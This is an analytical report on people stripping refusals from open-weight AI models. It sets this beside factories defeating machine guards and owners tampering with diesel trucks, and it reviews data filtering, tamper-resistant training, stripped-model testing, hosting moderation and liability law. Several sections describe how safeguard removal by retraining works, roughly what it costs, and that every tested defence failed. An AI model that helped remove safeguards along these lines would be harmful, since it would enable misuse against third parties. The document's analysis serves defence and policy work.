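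Removing a model's safeguards now takes very little effort. Among producers who used the one-command tool, 51% published more than one stripped model, compared with 25% to 31% of those who used retraining. The tool may have attracted more committed people, but the difference is also consistent with a second removal taking so little effort that even a slight reason is enough.

An adopter's decision is more like a machinist's. The adopter has a task, the refusals may or may not interfere with it, and the alternative requires a download and may reduce quality. The factory evidence on inconvenience is most likely to apply here.

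Suppose 50,000 people look for a copy of a model with its safeguards removed. Of these, 40,000 are tired of mistaken refusals, 9,000 want lawful material that the developer disallows, and 1,000 intend harm. If the developer halves over-refusal and this halves the first group, the total falls by 40% to 30,000, but still includes all 1,000 who intend harm. These numbers are invented, and the evidence that the first group would shrink in proportion to over-refusal is poor.

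The developer would still have achieved something, because the 20,000 people who stay with the ordinary model keep safeguards that may protect them or someone close to them, such as a teenager who uses the family computer. If they build applications, the safeguards protect their customers too. Lower demand might also lead redistributors to make fewer copies, since at least one of them takes requests, although one copy is enough for a criminal.

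Some people who use stripped models are not adopters in this sense. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram, where a developer can offer a stripped model as a chatbot. Someone who talks to such a bot may not know which model it runs on and may never have had a model refuse a request. Reducing over-refusal can affect these people only through the developer who chose the model.

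### A test case: diesel pickups

Illegal changes to diesel pickup trucks combine features of both cases. The owner decides whether to make the change, other people breathe the exhaust, and companies sell ready-made kits.

Modern diesel pickups have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and software that limits the pollution the engine produces. A kit for removing this equipment typically includes a software file that lets the engine run without it and without a warning light, and may include a plain pipe to replace the exhaust system. Owners use these kits to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, save fuel, get more power or customise the truck. In government tests, trucks without any of the controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

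The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the best count. Its *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) reports that people removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15% of the trucks originally certified with them. EPA expected these trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over their remaining lives.

EPA states that this figure covers only products that turned up in its civil investigations, so it is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationwide. It is too low in two respects, because it leaves out 12 product lines for which investigators had no sales data and trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the equipment.

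Other parts of the method could make the estimate too high. Confirmed sales account for only about 352,000 of the trucks. EPA estimated the rest by assuming that a distributor's records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's total sales. It also counted every sale as one altered truck and compared about ten years of sales with the trucks registered in 2016, although some altered trucks may have been scrapped by then.

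Even so, sales records are better evidence than the opinions in the German surveys. The 15% is close to the German estimates for permanent defeat (14.1% of safeguards, and later 10% of machines). So people will disable a safeguard that mainly protects strangers, perhaps about as often as one that protects their own hands. Trucks and presses differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it matters who gets hurt.

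Inconvenience explains only part of the tampering. EPA roughly estimates that about half of the trucks were no more than three years old. Most of their owners had probably needed few repairs to the controls, so more power or lower fuel bills may have mattered more to them than maintenance trouble. Like the model user who wants disallowed fiction, they wanted something the safeguard prevented.

The supply of kits resembles the supply of stripped models. Just 28 companies made the products used on all of the more than half a million trucks in EPA's estimate. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that one business that worked remotely charged up to $4,500 a truck and took in $4.3 million over two years, so it must have altered at least 950 trucks.

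But the software usually works on only one truck at a time. The buyer typically has to unlock it with the vehicle's identification number, presumably so that the seller gets paid for every truck. Each additional truck therefore needs another sale, which shutting down the seller can prevent. A stripped model has no such lock, and existing copies keep working if its producer stops.

This difference affects enforcement. EPA has mainly pursued the companies that make, sell and install the kits, while encouraging states to deal with owners. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* lists 172 civil cases from the 2020 to 2023 fiscal years, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases. EPA calls this significant progress but gives no count of altered trucks before and after, so it is unclear how much tampering the cases prevented.

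Enforcement then weakened sharply in January 2026, when the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with onboard diagnostics, the software that detects faulty emission controls. The department cited the efficient use of resources as one reason, in a statement quoted in E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. The decision could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. EPA's head of enforcement also told staff to stop criminal investigations of this kind.

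In July, President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of emissions offences, and in December he pardoned another nine and one of their companies. The company's owner had said it tuned more than 175,000 vehicles (Lockridge, 2026, *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons*).

Tampering is still illegal, and the government can still seek civil penalties. In July EPA issued guidance to carry out a presidential memorandum on the "freedom to fix" vehicles, and EPA's *What They Are Saying* (2026) presents favourable reactions to it. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the guidance adds little. Owners who take emission controls out of their approved state for a repair must still restore them before using the vehicle again (Arnold & Porter, *Freedom to Fix*, 2026).

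The fall in enforcement could show how much the threat of prosecution deterred tampering. But EPA is also trying to make the controls less of a nuisance, which would make the effect of enforcement harder to isolate. Many diesel engines lose power if the exhaust-cleaning fluid runs out or the system that uses it fails, and in July 2026 EPA proposed abolishing these power cuts. Figures from before any such change takes effect would most clearly show the effect of weaker enforcement alone.

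Abolishing the cuts might reduce tampering without reducing pollution. A driver who can run the truck at full power without the fluid has less need to buy a kit. Environmental groups make a similar objection in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. The 2% is an assumption by opponents of the proposal, not a forecast. The objection is still sound, and it also applies to process-observation mode.

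A letter by Szabo (2026), an EPA assistant administrator, describes a narrower remedy, a temporary override that would lift the engine restrictions during a repair and end automatically afterwards. If the fault remained, the restrictions would return. This is close to a good special operating mode, because it removes the obstruction for one task without leaving the safeguard off for other tasks. A developer of an open-weight model could offer a comparable mode for, say, security work, but could not make it end automatically on a computer the user controls.

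### Stakes that rise with each release

A press that could crush a hand in 2004 can do no more harm today, but the best open-weight models become more capable every few months. The same number of copies with their safeguards removed can therefore become more dangerous over time.

The best open-weight models are also not far behind the strongest closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its combined measure of capability. The lag on computer security is similar or somewhat longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026.

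These estimates suggest how long society has to prepare. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January, an open-weight model may have it between May and August, and a stripped version could follow within days. Delaying the first stripped copy by a month would noticeably lengthen that period, but a developer who only reduced over-refusal could not count on such a delay. The estimates don't show that the gap is closing in general, since Epoch AI's overall figure was about three months in October 2025.

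Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. In Epoch AI's October work, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this could strike while most users are still unprotected.

Four months may understate the practical gap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged an earlier version, GLM-5.2, significantly weaker at computer security than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Many stripped models are also small enough to run on a laptop. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, a much longer lag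 than four months.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In that article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is strongest for software that updates automatically, and Papadatos's for hospitals and other organisations that have to test every change before they install it.

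## Can model safeguards be made harder to remove, or less worth removing?

Keeping some hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data can make the model less dangerous after its safeguards are removed. Developers have had far less success in making refusals hard to remove, and in one broad test the safeguards failed in every model. The studies measured training steps and harmful answers, so they can't show whether fewer people remove safeguards or download models that have had them removed.

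Machine designers eliminate a hazard if they can, guard it if they can't, and warn people about whatever danger is left. ISO's procedure for interlocks belongs to the guarding step, and it has designers reduce the motive for defeating an interlock before they make defeat harder. Most remedies used in factories have a rough counterpart for open-weight models.

| Factory remedy | Counterpart for models | Whom it mainly affects |
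|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data | Adopters who want that knowledge |
| Make the interlock harder to defeat | Train the model to resist removal | Producers |
| Make the guard less of a nuisance | Fewer false refusals, adjustable safeguards | Adopters |
| Add a special operating mode | Verified access for professionals | Adopters with specialist work |
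| Assess the machine as if it had no safeguard | Test a stripped version before release | The developer |
| Confiscate the devices used for defeat | Moderation by hosting sites | Redistributors, and adopters through them |

Warnings correspond to the usage policies that developers publish with the weights. They restrain only people who mean to follow them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training-data filtering keeps a model from learning some dangerous knowledge, so a producer who removes the refusals exposes less.

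In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering training text to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text.

The filter first looks for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small AI classifier can then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For most of the training, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total.

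The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and on school and college biology.

The researchers then retrained the models, as an attacker would, on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics. It failed even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

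O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much resistance in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. The bigger obstacle may be finding the text to retrain the model on. The research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. But only one attacker would have to assemble the right text, because others could download the retrained model.

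An attacker can also give the model the missing knowledge while it runs. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with access to the abstracts. The researchers point out that someone with a search tool that finds the right papers could read them without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.

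Filtering is also limited in what it can remove. A model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and those facts come from a small share of its training documents, but it needs no special facts to write an insult or a scam letter from a fake relative asking for money. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies like these. Computer security is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate the two as an open question.

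Filtering virology out of a model's training data doesn't stop producers from stripping its safeguards, and most adopters would hardly notice the filtering, since few of them seem to want a stripped model for its virology. The advantage of filtering is that the knowledge is missing from every copy, including the stripped ones, but honest virologists lose it too.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

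The models in *Deep Ignorance* had modest capabilities. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half the questions on a standard test of weapons-related biology. Evidence from a more capable model is less encouraging.

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. The halving seems to have had little effect, but a model can still learn biology from half the text, so this is weak evidence against removing a subject thoroughly.

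In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and deleted individual medical tokens, which is more precise than dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they dropped whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

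The 7,000 figure measures how little medicine the model learned, and an attacker would not need 7,000 times the effort to teach it. Rathi and Radford found filtering about ten times as robust to retraining as a leading form of unlearning (training a finished model to forget a subject). They also found that filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the common worry that a model must understand a danger to recognise it.

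*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further by making the model worse at the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi inserted one step that trained the model to predict medical text badly. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
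|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 compared with filtering documents alone. The attacker needs about 20 books of medical text instead of one. That is a big improvement, but 20 medical books are still easy to find. Suppression would be more useful for a subject on which good text is scarce.

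Suppression became harder to undo as the models grew, but document filtering alone did not. If that trend continued, models of the size people use might be very hard to retrain. But the trend is based on four small models, and Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest. General ability hardly suffered, though the model lost some knowledge of biology along with its knowledge of medicine.

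Large developers may also worry that discarding data will make their models worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines filters that remove low-quality text and suggests that very large training runs may do better without them. Safety filters remove much less text, so the finding may not apply to them. Mislabelled documents are another problem, because the model can learn from any dangerous text the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that steers knowledge of a subject into a designated part of the weights. It copes better with labelling errors but uses more computing power.

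### Making refusals harder to remove

Training that makes refusals survive an attack is the nearest equivalent of a coded switch or a one-way screw on a machine guard. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to retrain the model for harm, checks how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt achieves less. The paper described TAR as the first method to hold up under the rigorous testing used in the study.

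Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues published a critique of how researchers judged the durability of safeguards like TAR. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that critique and a later study found that TAR resisted retraining poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

Other defences had the same problem. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defence in tests by other teams withstood several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is narrower than it looks, but running several hundred steps still takes very little work.

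Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the defences under the same conditions in *TamperBench*. They ran nine types of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 settings for each attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. Every model ended up with a harmfulness score above 0.74.

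Most defences made almost no difference. After the worst attack, an undefended version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.88 for harmfulness and a version defended with CRL scored 0.87. TAR did better, at about 0.76, but its exam score had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. Two other defences were like a machine guard that stops the machine from working but still lets a hand through. They left Llama models with exam scores of 0.07 to 0.09, roughly what guessing would score, and malicious attacks still raised the models' harmfulness to 0.70 or more on average.

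Some defences look better against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and data that was 98% harmless, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was above 0.8.

A defence that stopped most attempts to remove a safeguard would be well worth having in a factory, but it does little for open-weight models, because one skilled person can publish the modified model for everyone who failed.

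A defence that fails against malicious attacks could still limit accidental damage to safeguards. Companies often retrain a model on their own harmless data, and Hossain and colleagues found that this also weakens refusals. CRL was useless against malicious attacks, but it reduced average harmfulness after harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26, so adopters who never meant to remove the safeguards would keep more of them.

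*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that TAR and another defence can also fail against attacks that take little effort and no retraining, and that such defences tend to make models less useful.

There may also be a more basic limit. Many defences try to slow harmful retraining. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore the normal speed, with a linear increase in the model's size. The result covers a broad class of methods, including their own, but does not rule out methods that work on a different principle.

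### Giving people less reason to remove them

The gentler remedies are meant to reduce demand for models stripped of their safeguards. The simplest is to reduce false refusals, but current models already refuse few ordinary requests, and there is still no good estimate of how much a further reduction would lower demand.

Adjustable safeguards could better serve people who want lawful material that a developer disallows. A developer could train its model to obey a setting that the deployer controls, so a publisher of adult fiction could allow explicit scenes and a school could forbid them.

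Anyone who downloads the weights can change the setting, so it can unlock only what the developer would allow every user to do. That might include explicit fiction but would not include help with fraud. A setting for explicit fiction might still meet much of the demand for stripped models, since far more of them are advertised for sexual role-play than for specialist work.

It is harder to guess whether adopters would use the setting. Some already have a stripped model that works, and producers would keep stripping new releases for other customers. Deployers might also choose the loosest setting for everything to save trouble, as some firms use process-observation mode for jobs they could do with the door shut.

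Verified access is the closest equivalent to a machine's special operating mode with its own key. On a closed service, a developer can check that a customer works in a hospital or a security firm and relax the refusals for that account. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant that gives a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. Open weights have no account to check, so a developer would have to publish the model without certain abilities and supply them separately to people who had shown a need.

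*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build such a model. Each layer of the network has a large shared part and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, but the shared part learns from it only about half the time. Much of the model's knowledge of virology therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge.

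Roland and colleagues tested an 800-million-parameter model with deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With a module deleted, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as one never trained on it, and the lost ability was harder to restore by retraining than after unlearning. The pattern held for models of up to five billion parameters. However, the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, and the researchers expect an attacker with more text to recover some of the ability.

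The modules were meant to let a developer serve different versions of one model to different customers. For an open-weight release, the developer could publish the shared part and send the virology module only to vetted laboratories. But each module in the test had only 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If one laboratory leaked that file, anyone could add the module back to the model. A stolen key to a machine's special mode is less of a worry because it works on only one machine.

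Verified access would also reach only some adopters. Lin and colleagues counted 12% of stripped models as professional, and even if everyone who uses those models switched to a verified version, most of the demand would remain. The studies of modular training and filtering did not cover demand, so they provide no evidence that even these users would switch. A developer could test this by adding a setting or an access scheme to one release and comparing its share of stripped downloads with the previous release's.

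### Testing a stripped version before release

An operator using DGUV's incentive matrix has to imagine that the safeguard is absent, but an AI developer can actually remove a model's safeguards before releasing the weights and measure what the model can do without them. The results help the developer decide whether the model is safe to publish, given that somebody will probably remove the safeguards. Testing doesn't make removal harder or less common.

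OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in computer security, where it practiced on challenges from hacking competitions.

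In biology, the retrained model improved much, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal test but one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also tested the retrained model and found it about level with o3. It scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available.

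In computer security, the extra training hardly helped. The model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. None of the models could break into a simulated network without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI did not give rival models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so its comparison understates what an attacker could do with the rivals and overstates what gpt-oss added. This makes OpenAI's conclusion somewhat stronger. A more serious problem is that if each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

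The test's results also soon become outdated as attackers' methods improve, and the developer can't recall the weights after release. Results from one model are also a poor guide to the next generation. In 2025, gpt-oss could not get through a simple simulated network unaided, but by October 2026 another open-weight model was writing working attacks on Firefox.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example at first. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues (2025) knew of no leading open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release. Other developers may have begun since.

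Outsiders have run later tests, including *TamperBench* and Anthropic's test of September 2026, but on models that were already public. Such tests come too late to influence the release they examine. They could still make the next release easier to check, since Hossain and colleagues have published software that runs their attacks with a single script. The software measures how easily a model loses its refusals, but it doesn't train the model to be as dangerous as possible.

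Developers can also learn from a staged release, in which a small group, or customers of an online service, use the model before its weights become public. Casper and colleagues recommend this to watch for unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. They add that developers who let these early users retrain the model would usually not want to restrict the training data, because they want to see realistic misuse.

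That would also produce evidence on motives, which is otherwise scarce. If many early users retrained the model to stop refusing, the developer could see which requests they then made. People may behave better when they know the developer is watching, so the results would probably understate harmful use.

### Moderation by hosting sites

Other accounts often hold copies of a deleted model, so 10a Labs expects action against producers to achieve little and sees redistributors as the bottleneck in the supply.

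The largest redistributor made 2,905 of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs found. About 80% of its output is stripped models, so closing its account would affect relatively few ordinary models. But more than 5,000 copies would remain, and the figures don't show how many models would lose their only compressed copy. Others could also take over the work, which is largely automatic. One of the five largest redistributors is a conversion service run by three people.

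The third-largest account has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them are stripped, so closing it would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with stripped models. A site that could identify the stripped models could delete them and leave the rest.

Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites struggle to find models that break their rules, because there are so many models and testing each one is expensive. Researchers have developed ways to tell from the weights alone whether one model descends from another. A site could use these to link an unlabelled copy to a model already known to have had its safeguards removed, without testing the copy.

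A ban on labels such as "uncensored" would be easier to enforce. Producers could get around it by dropping the label, but that would make the models harder to find, because users search for those words. Casual users might then give up or settle for the ordinary version, while committed ones would learn the new code words from a forum. Researchers would also lose their main way of counting stripped models, so it would be hard to tell how well the ban had worked.

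The catalogues that install a model with one command may have more influence over casual adopters than the sites that store the files. 10a Labs argues that a stripped model is not really available to application developers at scale until somebody has compressed it and copied it to other sites. If the catalogue that offers the most widely used stripped family by default dropped it, someone building a malware generator would look elsewhere. But a developer who only wanted to summarise documents would probably install the next model listed, most likely one that still had its safeguards.

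## Who is responsible when someone else removes a safeguard?

When a defeated guard leads to an injury, the employer usually bears the main responsibility, because it controls the machine and is easy to find. Open-weight models have no equivalent of the employer. EU law places most of its duties on the original developer and very few on the person who removes the model's safeguards. If courts applied New York's machine cases to models, they would probably excuse the developer.

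### Makers and employers in Europe

EU machinery law has long required guards that are not easy to bypass. The 2006 report by Apfeld and colleagues describes how German law enforced this under an earlier version of the machinery directive. Regulators could object to a machine that broke the rule, and in serious cases the manufacturer had to recall it. A machine could also count as defective if it lacked a special mode for necessary work such as setup, or if the manufacturer had done nothing about foreseeable misuse.

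An injured person who sued had to prove that the machine was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer then had to prove that it had not been careless. Following the technical standards was not always enough, because the courts expected manufacturers to use the latest safety knowledge. Manufacturers also had to monitor their products after the sale for previously unnoticed dangers.

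But a manufacturer was unlikely to face criminal charges over an injury if somebody had defeated the machine's guard. The faulty design would have had to be the only cause of the injury, and Apfeld and colleagues thought courts could hardly assume that in such a case.

The employer had the heaviest duties, and no employment contract could waive them. A supervisor who noticed a missing guard and did nothing could be guilty of negligently causing bodily harm if a worker was then hurt. So could an operator who defeated a guard and left it that way for the next shift. Insurers could fine firms for some breaches even if nobody had been injured. Since most firms in the study tolerated defeated guards, many managers were taking a legal risk, perhaps without knowing it.

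The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The regulation still requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to make guards hard to bypass. A July 2026 amendment concerns AI that performs a safety function in a machine, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. It does not address the bypassing of guards.

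The regulation also covers people who alter machines. *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from the certification company Nemko, says that anyone who makes an unforeseen change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk takes on the manufacturer's duties, including adding a new CE mark. The regulation's own definition is narrower because the change must also require certain new protective measures. An employer who leaves a spare actuator in a switch therefore probably doesn't take on those duties, but is still responsible as an employer.

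### The hole in the safety gate

In the United States, state law governs most claims over dangerous products. The New York Court of Appeals set that state's rule on altered safeguards in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980).

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at a factory that moulded plastic beads onto nylon cord. The moulding machine's interlocked safety gate left no opening for a continuous string of beads, so the employer cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. The interlock still registered the gate as closed, so the machine could run despite the hole. In October 1971, the machine caught Robinson's hand.

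The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, knew about the holes because its staff had seen them in the employer's older machines. It had written to the employer to complain about them and refuse to change the gate. The dissenting judge noted that two-handed controls costing $200, or a different gate for $400 to $500, would have made the $28,000 machine safe for this work. A jury assigned Reed-Prentice 40% of the liability.

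The state's highest court overturned the verdict. It held that a manufacturer has to sell a safe machine but is not responsible if a buyer later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The court thought any other rule would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products.

This decision looks harsh in light of the factory research. The New York court considered only whether the gate protected people while it was intact. But the employer couldn't make its product with the gate intact, so under DGUV's matrix the incentive to defeat it would have been "high" and the machine unsafe. A German court applying the 2006 rules might well have found the design defective.

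The same rule protects the maker of an ordinary interlock. In a later New York state court case, someone had used a jumper wire to bypass the switch that cut a lift truck's power when the driver left the seat. The New York Appellate Digest reports that the companies sued over the truck were not liable, because the switch had worked when the truck was delivered.

### Products made to work without the safeguard

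A manufacturer can lose this protection if it deliberately made the product usable without its safeguard. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), a worker was injured using a forklift after his employer had taken off its removable overhead guard. The worker argued that the manufacturer had made the guard removable so that the forklift could work in low spaces such as the inside of a truck, according to Cetient. The New York Court of Appeals found enough evidence of that purpose for the case to go to trial.

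The exception does not apply just because a guard comes off easily. In a decision published by FindLaw, a guard swung aside on a hinge for cleaning, but nobody had shown that the machine did more without the guard or that the manufacturer meant the machine to run that way.

The manufacturer can also be liable if the safeguard was badly designed. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (New York Court of Appeals, 2014), a farmer bought a post hole digger whose plastic safety shield kept hitting the ground and breaking. After about four years, the farmer removed the shield permanently. A 16-year-old later lost an arm in the machine. The jury awarded $8.8 million and put 67% of the responsibility on the companies that designed, made and sold the digger.

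The court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the farmer had removed a shield that no longer protected anyone. The companies knew the shield might touch the ground but never tested whether it would survive the contact. The dissenting judge objected that a new shield cost $40, and that the rule from *Robinson* would be meaningless if it protected only manufacturers who had not been negligent.

### The duty to warn

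Luis Liriano, also 17, had worked in a supermarket's meat department for a week when he lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999), a critical article by two lawyers, describes the grinder's history. The manufacturer, Hobart, had riveted a guard to it, and the guard stayed on for more than 30 years until the supermarket removed it a few weeks before the accident. In 1962, just after making this grinder, Hobart began putting warnings on new ones against removing the guard.

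In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a safeguard, although Liriano could not win on the grinder's design. A warning costs much less than a guard that nobody can remove. A federal court then upheld the verdict against Hobart, reasoning that someone who can see that a grinder is dangerous may still not know that a guard exists. The jury had assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket, and a second jury assigned Liriano a third of the responsibility.

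Bowbeer and Killoran object that the court let the jury assume a label would have prevented the accident. Liriano could not read English, and an earlier label telling users to push the meat in with a stick had already gone missing. The criticism is fair and fits the British finding that experienced operators think warning signs are only for apprentices. But Liriano was new to the job, so he was the sort of worker a sign might have helped.

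### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source providers can skip much of the documentation but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

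The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. They also gave the AI Office, which supervises these models, new powers to demand information, run evaluations and order remedies.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. For models with systemic risk, the code calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. This is the closest AI law comes to the rule that machine guards must not be easy to bypass. A strict reading would rule out most powerful open-weight releases, since the safeguards of every model in *TamperBench* failed. A more workable reading would let the developer show that the model is acceptably safe even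 without its refusals, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

Meta refused to sign the code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act.

### What the AI Act requires of people who strip models

The Act does not settle who is responsible after somebody modifies a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines give an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as went into the original model.

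Hardly anyone who removes a model's safeguards will come near that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is about 1.3 × 10^25. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Retraining the model's 405 billion parameters on ten million tokens to remove its refusals would therefore take 6 × 405 billion × 10 million, or about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, which is about two millionths of the threshold.

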